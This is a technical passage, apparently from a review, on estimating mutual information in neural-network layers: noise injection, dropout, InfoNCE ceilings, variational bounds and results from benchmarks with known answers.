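Finite-precision arithmetic makes the mutual information finite, but rarely more useful. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values, so one unit can carry at most 11.1 nats and 1,000 units can carry about 11,090. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has an entropy of at most 4,347 nats, so the layer can easily keep every image distinct. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, note that for a data set of N inputs, the mutual information after rounding this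 fine is still log N unless the network maps different inputs to the same point.

With finite precision, some different inputs produce the same activation. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh gives exactly 1 for both 10 and 11, but in 64-bit arithmetic the two results differ. I(X;T) could therefore change with the number format even if the network's answers stayed the same.

### What InfoNCE gives for a deterministic layer

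If the activations vary continuously, no two inputs in a random batch share an activation vector. A perfect critic can therefore always match each activation vector to its input, so InfoNCE equals log K for every batch size K and grows without limit as K increases. With discrete inputs, InfoNCE approaches the input entropy H(X) when K is much larger than the number of possible inputs.

With a real critic, the estimate stops growing sooner. For the unit that copies a number between 0 and 1, a critic might only be able to tell whether an input is within 0.0005 of the activation. As K grows, more of the wrong inputs fall inside this window of width 0.001, and the estimate levels off near log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A noisy layer that carried 6.9 nats could produce the same curve. A sharper critic would raise the plateau for the deterministic unit but not for the noisy layer. However, a researcher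 who failed to raise it could not be sure whether the layer or the training was the limit.

The estimate for a deterministic layer therefore measures usable information, and it can differ between layers simply because one places its activations closer together. Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating I(X;T) from samples when the true value is infinite, because the result depends more on the estimator and the data set than on the mutual information.

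### Adding noise for the measurement

The most common remedy is to add independent Gaussian noise Z to the recorded activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. The quantity is then I(X;T+Z), which measures how well an observer with limited precision could tell the inputs apart. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, recommend adding noise or rounding whenever both variables are continuous, although their paper mainly addresses a different problem that arises when the input determines its label.

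For example, four equally likely inputs might produce activations of −1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1 at a single unit. Without noise, the information is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes no practical difference, because the activations are at least ten standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the sign is still almost certain and provides log 2, or 0.693 nats. But two activations with the same sign are half a standard deviation apart, so information about which one occurred adds only 0.030 nats, for a total of about 0.72 nats.

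Now suppose the same unit had evenly spaced activations earlier in training.

| Noise standard deviation | Earlier: −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | Later: −1, −0.9, 0.9, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

With noise of 0.05, the information falls by 0.27 nats during training, because the activations within each pair end up close together. With noise of 0.2, it rises by 0.32 nats, because the pairs move apart. Each result is correct for its level of noise, while the information in the network without noise stays at 1.39 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar reversal when training a single noisy tanh unit. With little noise, the information rose and then fell as three inputs merged, but with more noise it only rose.

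The result also depends on the scale of the activations. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that widening the noise has the same effect as shrinking the activations. If the next layer multiplied the four later activations by 20, noise of 0.2 in that layer would have the same effect as noise of 0.01 before the multiplication, and the measured information would rise from 0.72 to 1.39 nats. This increase does not violate the data processing inequality, because the next layer receives the clean activations, not the noisy ones used in the measurement.

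Amjad and Geiger recommend adapting the noise to the statistics of the activations, so that rescaling them cannot change the result of the measurement. *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024) takes a related approach to training representations, normalizing them before adding noise. In a layer with many units, one must still choose how much noise to add to each. Noise of the same size everywhere can drown out a unit with small activations even if the next layer gives that unit a large weight. If the noise is instead proportional to each unit's spread, a unit that hardly varies and has no effect on the output counts as much as any other.

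### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues instead add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. Each layer computes from the previous layer's noisy activations, so the information is finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality.

Some kinds of randomness do not make the information finite. Adilova and colleagues proved that dropout, a common training method that switches off units at random, leaves the information infinite under the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem. This is because there is always some chance that every unit stays on, which makes the layer deterministic. More generally, they proved that with random on-off patterns the information is zero if the patterns almost always block the signal completely, and infinite otherwise.

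Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1, makes the mutual information between the input and the activations finite. The proof requires that the inputs be bounded and that the activations not concentrate too heavily near zero. Every later layer in a simple feed-forward network then also has finite mutual information with the input, by the data processing inequality. Because the noise grows in proportion to the activations, multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not change the mutual information. But networks normally run without dropout after training, so the finite value does not apply to the network in use.

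A designer can also choose noise that makes the calculation exact. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) builds the noise from repeated, weakened copies of the layer's output for other inputs. As a result, the noise ε has the same distribution as the noisy activations T. If the layer multiplies the noise by a factor s, then h(T|X) = h(ε) + log s in one dimension, where h is differential entropy. Since h(ε) = h(T), subtraction gives

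I(X;T) = −log s.

The 20-dimensional Gaussian example has this property. Each coordinate of T is a standard Gaussian, and its noise is a standard Gaussian multiplied by 0.607. The formula gives −log 0.607 = 0.5 nats per coordinate, or 10 nats in total. But this method requires a network designed around the noise, so it does not work on an ordinary trained network.

Noise can also be added to the input. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2023) reports that, on two sets of small images, this kept the representations closer to those of a deterministic network than adding noise inside the network did. With noise Z added to the input X, a layer's information about X cannot exceed I(X;X+Z), and rescaling the activations does not change that information. However, the information is again the same for every layer that transforms the noisy input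 invertibly. Also, p(t|x) usually has no formula, because the noise has passed through the network.

### Rounding and coarser variables

Rounding the activations of a deterministic network gives I(X;round(T)) = H(round(T)), which measures how the inputs spread over the cells. The result depends on the width and position of the cells. In the four-input example, cells of width 0.6 with a boundary at 0 put each pair in one cell and give 0.69 nats. Moving the boundaries so that one lies at −0.95 separates the two negative activations but keeps the positive ones together, which gives 1.04 nats. In a wide layer, almost every input can fall into its own cell even if the cells are coarse, as in the 20-dimensional Gaussian example, so the result is often log N.

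One can also replace X with something coarser, such as the class of an image. The information is then at most the logarithm of the number of classes. But if the network keeps all the inputs distinct, the activations at every layer contain everything the inputs contained about the class, so the information is still constant across layers. A measurement with a particular decoder would show how easily that decoder could extract the class, which may well differ between layers.

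Replacing T with the network's final decision also makes the information finite. With ten possible answers, it cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats. This measures how much the decision reveals about the input, but not any other information in the activations.

### Two-sided bounds with known noise

Known noise has a large practical advantage, because the researcher can calculate p(t|x) and does not have to train a critic. Write g(x) for the clean activations that an input produces. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

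log p(t|x) = −‖t − g(x)‖²/(2σ²) + constant.

The squared distance between the noisy and clean activations therefore replaces the critic's score. The constant cancels in both bounds below, which come from Poole and colleagues.

Take a matched pair and K − 1 other inputs, drawn independently. Let a be the density p(t|x) for the matching input and b the average density for the others. The lower bound is InfoNCE with log p(t|x) as its critic:

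I(X;T) ≥ E[log a / ((a + (K − 1)b)/K)].

The critic log p(t|x) is the best possible one because it equals the log of the density ratio p(t|x)/p(t) plus log p(t), which depends only on t and so cancels between the numerator and denominator. The denominator is the average density of t over all K inputs, including the one that produced t.

The upper bound leaves out the match:

I(X;T) ≤ E[log a/b].

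This is the rate with b as the model q(t) of the activations. The rate is an upper bound on the mutual information for any model that is independent of the matched pair, and b is independent of that pair once the other K − 1 inputs are fixed. The bound still holds after averaging over those inputs.

Writing u for a/b, the distance between the two bounds is

E[log(1 + (u − 1)/K)].

The interval is narrow if u is far below K for almost all matched pairs. A pair with u = 22,000 contributes 5.8 nats to its width if K = 64, but only 0.02 nats if K is a million. As the noise in a layer with continuous activations shrinks to zero, the lower bound approaches log K and the upper bound grows without limit.

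In the four-input example with noise of 0.01, a batch of K = 64 gives an expected lower bound of 1.36 nats and an expected upper bound of 1.41 nats, and the true value is 1.39. With K = 4, the lower bound is 0.92 nats and the upper bound is more than 2,000 nats. The upper bound is so large because, one time in eight, the other three inputs all have activations of the opposite sign, so the observed activation has an extremely small density under b. With noise of 0.2 and K = 64, the bounds are about 0.02 nats apart.

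The 20-dimensional Gaussian example is much harder. With K = 64, the lower bound cannot exceed 4.16 nats, and the upper bound is between 10 and 34.4 nats. A single batch can also give an interval that does not contain the true value, because both inequalities hold only on average.

If the researcher treats N recorded inputs as the whole population, there are also bounds that require no random noise at all. Geiger's review gives a pair of formulas that use only the distances between clean activation vectors. The lower bound is

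−(1/N) Σᵢ log [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖²/(8σ²))],

and replacing 8σ² with 2σ² gives the upper bound. For the four activations, they give 0.71 and 0.75 nats with noise of 0.2, and 0.91 and 1.26 nats with noise of 0.05. The bounds are tight if the activations form clusters that are very compact and very far apart relative to σ. They are loose at intermediate distances. They also show that the information depends only on the distances between activations, measured in units of the noise.

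All these formulas require p(t|x), which the researcher knows when the noise is added after the network has run. In a network with noise in several layers, the density of a deep layer's activations given the input is an average over all the earlier noise. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore run each input through the network many times and place a Gaussian around each resulting activation vector. They then estimate the entropy of the activations with and without a fixed input.

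The error of Goldfeld and colleagues' estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n samples, but the factor multiplying 1/√n grows exponentially with the number of units. The same group had earlier proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any accurate estimator that must work for every input distribution. For one small network, four billion samples were needed for the theorem to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats. They used four million instead, because adding more no longer changed the result.

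### Whether to treat the noise as part of the network

The argument for including the noise is clearest if the network was trained with it. Any distinction that a later layer needs must then be large enough to survive the noise, so the measured information reflects something the network has to preserve. Small amounts of noise may do little harm. On handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues counted an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1, 86 with noise of 0.2 and 2,200 with noise of 0.5. When the noise was small, the internal representations also remained similar to those of the deterministic network.

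A researcher who adds noise to an existing deterministic network measures a different network. Adilova and colleagues object that people rarely use networks with additive noise in practice, which limits what such experiments can show. The amount of noise may also depend on the estimator. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend tuning the noise for performance on new data, but they sometimes used more noise than this because their estimator needed fewer samples when the noise was larger.

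*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) defends using a nearby noisy or rounded network, whose mutual information is finite, to bound the original network's generalization error. This error is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. A bound on the substitute's error, plus a term for the distance between the two networks, also bounds the original's error. This does not make the substitute's mutual information an estimate of the original's.

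For a network trained without noise, the measurement can be checked by adding the same noise to the layer and running the rest of the network on the result. If the outputs hardly change, the later layers do not depend much on differences finer than the noise, and the measured information describes the layer precisely enough for the task. If the outputs change a lot, the measurement has discarded differences that the network uses. Usually a range of noise levels passes this check, so a curve of information against σ is more informative than a single value. In the four-input example, the curve would be at 1.39 nats at low noise and fall towards 0.69 as the members of each pair become indistinguishable.

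## Experiments on artificial data with a known answer

When researchers construct the pairs of X and T themselves, they know the true mutual information and can check estimates against it. Estimates from trained critics have come within a few hundredths of a nat of the true value when X and T shared a little information through a simple pattern. The estimates were off by several nats, and usually too low, when the variables shared more information, when that information was spread over many weak links, or when the distributions had awkward shapes.

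### Gaussians, plain and distorted

In 2019, Poole and colleagues compared the main bounds on the 20-dimensional Gaussian example. As the critic trained, they raised the correlation in stages, so the true mutual information rose from 2 to 10 nats. They drew a new batch of 64 pairs at every training step. For a harder version, they multiplied T by a random matrix and cubed each coordinate of the result. Both operations are invertible, so the true value stayed the same, but the relationship between X and T was no longer linear.

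InfoNCE levelled off at log 64, or 4.16 nats, and the NWJ estimates varied widely. The interpolated bound with α = 0.01 gave the best estimates on the distorted data. Poole and colleagues then tuned each method separately, trying different learning rates, network sizes, critic types and batches of up to 512 pairs. The table shows the best estimate from each method, in nats.

| Estimator | Gaussian, true value 4 | Gaussian, true value 10 | Distorted, true value 4 | Distorted, true value 10 |
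|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 3.6 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| NWJ | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| NWJ with a critic trained by logistic regression | 3.0 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Interpolated bound | 3.8 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 8.2 |

Every estimate is too low. InfoNCE cannot exceed log 512, or 6.2 nats, which accounts for most of its error on the plain Gaussians. Its drop to 4.8 nats on the distorted data must have another cause, since the true value did not change. When Poole and colleagues gave NWJ the exact formula for p(t|x), so that it had to learn only the marginal density of T, its estimates were correct to one decimal place at every level up to 10 nats. Most of NWJ's error in the table therefore came from learning how T depends on X.

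NWJ gave better and steadier estimates with a joint critic, which takes x and t together, than with a separable critic, which takes the dot product of two vectors. InfoNCE and the interpolated bound were less sensitive to the choice of critic.

Song and Ermon ran a similar test with SMILE and with their three-model generative estimate, which they built with normalizing flows. They kept the batch size of 64, trained for 4,000 steps at each level, and distorted the data by cubing T without first mixing its coordinates. The results below are for 10 nats, with the joint critic for methods that need one.

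| Estimator | Gaussian: average error | Gaussian: standard deviation | Cubed: average error | Cubed: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.89 | below 0.1 | 5.99 | 0.1 |
| NWJ | 2.97 | 9.9 | 4.70 | 1.8 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.16 | 0.5 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 2.16 | 0.5 |
| SMILE without clipping | 0.22 | 1.2 | 2.81 | 1.0 |
| Three flows | 0.17 | 0.4 | 3.55 | 1.0 |

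The errors are absolute values. The scatter for NWJ on the Gaussians is doubtful. It corresponds to a variance of 99, but Song and Ermon also give a mean squared error of 28, and a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the variance.

SMILE's near-perfect result with τ = 1 is partly luck, because the trained critic's shortfall happened to cancel the error from clipping. With a perfect critic, nearly all mismatched pairs would have ratios below the lower clipping limit, and the estimate would be about 11 nats. On the cubed data, the two errors did not cancel.

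The flows did best on the plain Gaussians but worse than SMILE on the cubed ones, where they were off by 1.02 nats even when the true value was 2. The density of a cubed Gaussian is infinite at zero and has long tails, so a flow would have to compress the space around zero without limit to reproduce it. A critic doesn't model the density of T on its own, but it also has to undo the cubing to find how T relates to X. An estimate for a real layer could therefore be wrong by several nats just because of the shape of the activations' distribution.

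### Difference of entropies in 128 dimensions

McAllester and Stratos extended the Gaussian test to 128 coordinates in each variable, with correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. They tuned every method to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, so the table shows each method's best performance.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
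|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| Donsker-Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Interpolated bound | 2.77 | 8.18 | 10.45 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

McAllester and Stratos warn that the higher values from NWJ, Donsker-Varadhan and MINE are not typical, because these methods were very unstable and often ran into numerical overflow. The difference of entropies was stable and missed the largest value by only 2%.

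This success is largely due to the choice of models. The Gaussian version assumes the correct family of distributions, so the network has little to learn except how to predict each coordinate of X from T. The logistic version assumes the wrong family, but this does no harm here. The KL divergence between a Gaussian and its best-fitting logistic distribution is the same whatever the Gaussian's width, so the model of X and the model of X given T have the same error, and subtraction removes it. For an image or a sentence, the distribution of X given the activations may have a very different shape from the distribution of X, so the errors may not cancel. The failure of the flows on cubed data is a better guide to such cases.

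### Heavy tails and twisted shapes

In 2023, Czyż and colleagues published a set of 40 tasks, each with 10,000 pairs, up to 25 coordinates per variable and a true mutual information of up to about 2 nats. Most estimators were accurate on one-dimensional variables and on multivariate Gaussians. The hardest tasks used Student distributions, which have heavy tails. To generate a pair, one draws independent Gaussian vectors for X and T and divides both by the same random number. X and T are then linked only through their shared scale, so when one is unusually large, the other tends to be large too. With one coordinate each and the heaviest tails in common use (one degree of freedom), their mutual information is 0.22 nats.

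When the data had heavy tails, the estimates from both the critics and the nearest-neighbour method were well below the true value. Czyż and colleagues shortened the tails with an inverse hyperbolic sine, which preserves the mutual information. The estimates improved but were still too low. They suspect that much of the information lies in regions that samples rarely cover, and they found that the critics had not learned the correct density ratio.

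In an example from Foresti and colleagues, X and T both fall in one wide interval 99% of the time, and fall together in one of 1,000 narrow intervals the other 1%. The mutual information is 0.125 nats, and the pairs in the narrow intervals account for 92% of it. A sample of 10,000 pairs contains only about 100 of these, so most of the narrow intervals are empty. When Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on data of this kind, the estimates were biased because the estimators failed to learn the rare part of the distribution.

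The geometry of the data can also reduce the range in which an estimator is accurate. When Czyż and colleagues trained critics on Gaussians with three coordinates per variable, the estimates were accurate up to about 5 nats. After they twisted the data into a spiral, the estimates were already inaccurate at 2 nats.

Generative estimators are sensitive to the shape of the distribution as well. In the 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, the diffusion estimator MINDE gave about 100 nats on 64-dimensional Gaussians whose true mutual information was 128 nats. They then transformed each coordinate separately to make it uniform between 0 and 1. This left the true value unchanged, but the estimate fell to about 50 nats because the score of a uniform variable jumps at the edges of its range.

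This suggests transforming each activation before measuring, as a precaution, so that its values are roughly Gaussian, which takes little compute. The transformation is invertible, so it can't change the true mutual information. But it acts on one coordinate at a time, so it cannot undo a spiral, and Czyż and colleagues found no way of preparing the data that helped consistently across their tasks.

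### Images and text with known information

In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) built realistic pairs by controlling what the two members share. They picked a digit, 0 or 1, with equal probability and then chose two different handwritten images of it, one for X and one for T. The images have only the digit in common, so if the digit is always legible, the mutual information equals its entropy, 0.693 nats. Tiling ten such images into a larger one gives 6.93 nats. For text, they replaced the images with numerical representations of film reviews from the language model BERT, pairing positive reviews with positive ones and negative with negative.

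To obtain values in between, Lee and Rhee switch the digit in T with probability β. Each digit then contributes

log 2 + β log β + (1 − β) log(1 − β)

nats. With β = 0.1 this is 0.368 nats, the same as for the unit that responds correctly to bright and dark images nine times in ten.

They used a joint critic with two layers. At a true value of 6.93 nats, the root-mean-square errors were as follows, converted from bits.

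| Estimator | Gaussian | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.97 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| NWJ | 2.07 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Donsker-Varadhan | about 2,200 | 2.14 | 1.06 |
| MINE | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| SMILE without clipping | 0.78 | 1.53 | 1.09 |

InfoNCE's error is nearly the same in every column, which is consistent with a ceiling of log 64 on its estimates. Among the other methods, none is best on all three kinds of data. SMILE with τ = 1 has the smallest error on text but is worse than NWJ and MINE on images. When the true mutual information is 1.39 nats, the methods' errors are much closer together, ranging from 0.26 to 0.37 nats on images.

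Donsker-Varadhan estimates were far more stable on images and text than on Gaussians. Lee and Rhee take this as a sign that Gaussian tests can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. But their images share only a few easily read yes-or-no facts, which makes the dependence simple for a critic to learn, whereas a layer's activations depend on the input in many more ways.

Critics can also give accurate estimates when the link between images is continuous, if it carries little information. Foresti and colleagues paired 50,000 handwritten digits by class, using all ten digits, and in a separate test linked the images by brightness instead. Brightness varies continuously, so it can carry more information than the class. At a true value of 1 nat, the Donsker-Varadhan error was 0.08 nats for brightness and 0.34 for the class, but the brightness errors grew quickly at higher true values. The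 table gives the errors on raw pixels, in nats.

| Estimator | Same digit, true value 2.3 | Linked brightness, true value 3 | Linked brightness, true value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker-Varadhan | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.30 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 1.64 | 3.49 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

InfoNCE did not finish within the time limit because it needed too many runs of the joint critic. Neither the diffusion model nor the Donsker-Varadhan estimate was consistently more accurate when the true mutual information was 4 nats or less, but at 5 nats the diffusion model's error was less than half that of the Donsker-Varadhan estimate.

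### Large true information

Poole and colleagues replaced the trained critic with the true density ratio to isolate the effect of large mutual information. With no critic to train, neither the number of dimensions nor overfitting could cause an error. As the true mutual information grew, InfoNCE underestimated it by more. NWJ was correct on average, but its variance grew rapidly, as the variance theorem requires. The interpolated bound lay between the two, and for some batch sizes and true values its mean squared error was lower than that of either.

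The pattern is similar with trained critics. In Song and Ermon's tests on Gaussians, which varied only the correlation, the InfoNCE error rose from 0.25 nats when the true mutual information was 2 nats to 2.31 at 6 and 5.89 at 10. The remedies are larger batches, clipping, the interpolated bound, and estimators without a ceiling. Ryu and colleagues report record accuracy on mutual information benchmarks for InfoNCE-anchor, which has no ceiling. Foresti and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so there is no direct test of it against diffusion on the same data.

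The accuracy of an estimate depends on how many coordinates share the information, as well as on the total amount. Foresti and colleagues found that with one to three coordinates per variable, every estimator levelled off at high true values, even on Gaussians. They suggest that numerical precision is partly responsible. However, MINDE recovered 100 nats when the information was spread over 64 coordinates, which is less than 2 nats per coordinate.

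A diffusion estimator has particular trouble with information concentrated in a few coordinates. It learns from data with added noise, and for numerical reasons the noise never starts at exactly zero. Foresti and colleagues consider two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which share 10 nats. Almost all of this information lies in tiny differences. If the noise starts at a variance of 0.001 in both variables, only 3.1 nats remain. Starting with less noise recovers more of the information but makes the scores steeper and harder to learn.

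A layer's estimate could therefore be too low either because the layer carries a lot of information or because it encodes a moderate amount in small differences between activations. A larger batch helps in the first case by raising InfoNCE's ceiling, but it doesn't help when the critic or diffusion model cannot resolve the small differences.

### Many coordinates and few shared patterns

The number of recorded coordinates had little effect on the estimates in an experiment by Lee and Rhee. They used pairs of images that shared one binary digit, or 0.693 nats, and varied the image size from 100 to 10,000 pixels. The NWJ estimate was 0.69 nats at every size, and the InfoNCE estimate stayed between 0.68 and 0.69.

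Resizing only adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so Lee and Rhee also tested irrelevant variation. They placed the digits on unrelated photographs and gradually strengthened the background. When the true value was 1.39 nats, all the estimates fell sharply once the background exceeded about 40% strength. At full strength, only MINE gave an estimate above zero. A bright background can hide parts of a digit, so a small part of the decline may be a real loss of information, but Lee and Rhee argue that the digits remain recognisable overall. A critic must learn which of thousands of varying pixels matter, and if it fails, the estimate is too low.

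The number of separate links between X and T also makes estimation difficult. Czyż and colleagues isolated this effect using Gaussians with ten coordinates per variable, keeping the true mutual information at 1 nat. They began with equal, weak correlations between all the coordinates, so that X and T were related only through the sum of each variable's coordinates. They then weakened these correlations and strengthened the ones between matching coordinates, until ten separate pairs carried 0.1 nats each. Finally, they reduced the number of pairs and strengthened those that remained.

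When the shared information was spread across ten weakly related pairs instead of a single direction, every estimator became less accurate except one that assumes Gaussian data. As the number of pairs fell again, the critics became more accurate because they could detect the few strong links, but the nearest-neighbour method continued to get worse. The total information, number of coordinates and sample size were constant, so the critics' errors must have come from the number of patterns they had to learn. This supports the argument by Abdelaleem and colleagues that the difficulty of an estimate depends on the dimension of the shared structure.

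Estimates on the Gaussian benchmarks were also lower when the information was spread over more coordinates. Poole and colleagues' tuned NWJ estimate was 3.5 nats when about 4 nats were spread over 20 coordinates, and McAllester and Stratos's was 2.0 nats when 4.13 nats were spread over 128. The comparison is only rough because the training schedules differed, but each coordinate in the larger problem carried just 0.03 nats, a very weak signal. Lee and Rhee increased the number of independent sources of shared information from 1 to 100 and found that estimates became unreliable beyond about 4 sources for Gaussians, 36 for images and 64 for text.

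The thousands of activations in a large layer may together reflect a few properties of the input, or each may reflect a slightly different one. Critics are much better suited to the first case. In the second, they underestimate the mutual information, but more pairs or a model with the right structure can reduce the error. The difference of entropies did so well in 128 dimensions because its models treated the coordinates separately, so they had to learn 128 simple relationships instead of one complicated function of 256 numbers.

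### Overfitting and the size of the critic

Both Poole and colleagues and McAllester and Stratos drew new pairs at every training step, so their critics had no fixed set of pairs to memorise. A researcher studying a network often has a fixed data set, and Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover this case.

The direction of the error then depends on which pairs the researcher uses for the final estimate. On the training pairs, memorisation pushes the estimate up. On new pairs it pushes the estimate down, because the critic gives confident scores that have no basis. Suppose X and T are independent, and an overfitted critic gives new pairs random Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation s, whether or not the pairs match. The Donsker-Varadhan bound is then

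0 − log E₀[e^{f(x,t)}] = −s²/2.

With s = 2, the result is −2 nats, although the true value is zero.

Foresti and colleagues varied the number of training pairs and the width of the critic's hidden layers, using one-dimensional variables. The table gives InfoNCE's average error in nats over all their distributions.

| Training pairs | 16 units wide | 128 units wide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.70 | 3.16 |
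| 500 | 1.47 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| 5,000 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.14 | 1.07 |

The wider critic is worse with up to 1,000 pairs and slightly better with 5,000 or more, as one would expect from overfitting. MINE does not show this pattern. With 100 pairs, its error was 2.50 nats at a width of 16 and 1.90 at a width of 128. Foresti and colleagues conclude that network size has little effect overall and that 500 pairs are enough if the mutual information is low. The error of about 1.1 nats that remains with 10,000 pairs hardly changes with more data or a larger critic, so overfitting cannot explain it.

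Lee and Rhee also found almost no correlation between the critic's depth and accuracy when they varied it from one to five layers on Gaussians, images and text, with a true value of 1.39 nats. These are easy problems, however, and a small critic may be too simple for the dependence between a large network's activations and its inputs. The type of critic mattered more than its depth. The joint critic was reliable on all three kinds of data. The separable critic worked well on images and text, but its estimates scattered widely on Gaussians. A bilinear critic, which multiplies x and t by a single trained matrix, was inaccurate on images and text.

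A diffusion estimator tends to overestimate mutual information when it learns from too few pairs. If X and T are independent, the two scores that MINDE compares should be identical, so any difference between the learned scores is error, and squaring makes it positive. Foresti and colleagues found that generative estimators needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. On image features that were independent, the version of MINDE that models X and T jointly was off by 4.06 nats, while the conditional version, which models only X, was off by 0.07 nats.

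To limit a critic's overfitting, researchers usually stop training when the estimate on separate pairs stops rising, then compute the final estimate on pairs that played no part in that decision. Repeating the whole procedure with half of the data is a useful check. If the estimate falls a lot, the sample was probably too small, and the full-data estimate may still be below the true value. But the two estimates can agree and still be wrong. If the true value is above InfoNCE's ceiling, the estimate can't reach it however many pairs the researcher collects.

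### Compressing the variables first

A researcher can also reduce each variable to a short list of features and estimate the mutual information between the features. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the features cannot exceed that between the original variables, so a lower bound for the features is also a lower bound for the original variables.

Foresti and colleagues tested this with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They paired photographs of the same class, so the true value was at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. Critics failed completely on the raw pixels. After a trained image network had reduced each photograph to 16 features, the errors were at most:

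| Estimator | Largest error with 16 features | Largest error with 512 features |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov) | 0.01 | exceeded the time limit |
| Donsker-Varadhan | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| NWJ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.23 | numerically unstable |

The oldest method in the table, a nearest-neighbour estimator, was the most accurate once the data were compressed to few enough features. But compression does not guarantee accuracy, since another nearest-neighbour estimator returned zero for the same 16 features at every true value of the mutual information.

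In principle, a critic could learn the compression on its own, because irrelevant pixels do not affect the density ratio. Foresti and colleagues conclude that critics often fail to learn it in practice, and that compression is worthwhile even for neural estimators. Generative estimators have another reason to benefit, because they must model everything in X, including information it does not share with T.

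However, the photographs had only their class in common, so the researcher knew in advance what the compression had to keep, and the 16 features happened to keep it. The information shared between an input and a layer's activations includes every detail of the input that the layer retains, and nobody has a list of those details. Features that capture an image's class may omit its background, its lighting and the exact position of each object. The estimate could then be accurate for the compressed variables but far too low for the layer. Near-perfect results at 2.3 nats are therefore not evidence that 16 features would be enough for a layer that carries hundreds of nats.

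### Known information in a network's layers

Lee and Rhee also ran their estimators on the layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, which they had trained on handwritten digits. They passed both images of each pair through the network and estimated the mutual information between the two sets of activations at the same layer. They knew the true value because the two images shared only their digits.

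The estimates were accurate at the upper layers but much too low at the lower layers. They rose in steps, at the points where the size of the network's layers changes. This happened with every estimator that Lee and Rhee tried. The true information cannot rise in this way, because the network computes the upper layers from the lower ones. By the data processing inequality, the lower layers must then carry at least as much of the shared information as the upper layers do.

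The estimates probably rose with depth because the network makes information about the digit easier for the critic to extract. In the upper layers, images of the same digit have similar activations, so a small critic can match them easily. In the lower layers, the same information is mixed with details of the handwriting. A researcher with no known answer to compare with might wrongly conclude from the estimates that the network creates information about the digit in its deeper layers.

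Lee and Rhee also put data through three invertible networks, which cannot lose information, and the estimates remained accurate, so using a network does not by itself explain the result. The spiral of Czyż and colleagues is also invertible, but it made estimates much worse. Whether a transformation harms an estimate therefore depends on how hard it makes the relationship for the critic to learn, and estimates for two layers can differ by several nats even if both layers contain the same information.

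## Tests on real data where the true value is unknown

For any distribution, mutual information is zero between independent variables, cannot increase when one variable is processed further, and adds up across independent pairs of variables. If an estimator breaks one of these rules on photographs or text, at least one of its estimates must be wrong, even if the true value is unknown. Song and Ermon turned the rules into three tests in 2019, and none of the estimators they tried passed all three.

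### Images with hidden rows

Song and Ermon used MNIST, which contains 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs. X is an image, and T is a copy with every pixel below the top t rows set to zero. Like most network layers, this masking is a deterministic function of the input. Because pixels take discrete values, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the top t rows. That entropy is unknown, but it is zero when t = 0 and cannot fall as t increases.

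| Test | Estimate | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Î(X;T) as t grows from zero | starts at 0 and never falls |
| Data processing | Î(X,X; T,h(T)) / Î(X;T), where h hides three more rows | 1 |
| Additivity | Î(X₁,X₂; T₁,T₂) / Î(X;T), for two independent images | 2 |

In the data-processing test, the extra copy of the image and the extra, more heavily masked copy of T contain nothing new, so the estimate should not change. The ratios cancel any constant factor, so they cannot reveal an estimator that is always off by the same factor. Song and Ermon accept this because such an estimator would still be useful for raising or lowering mutual information.

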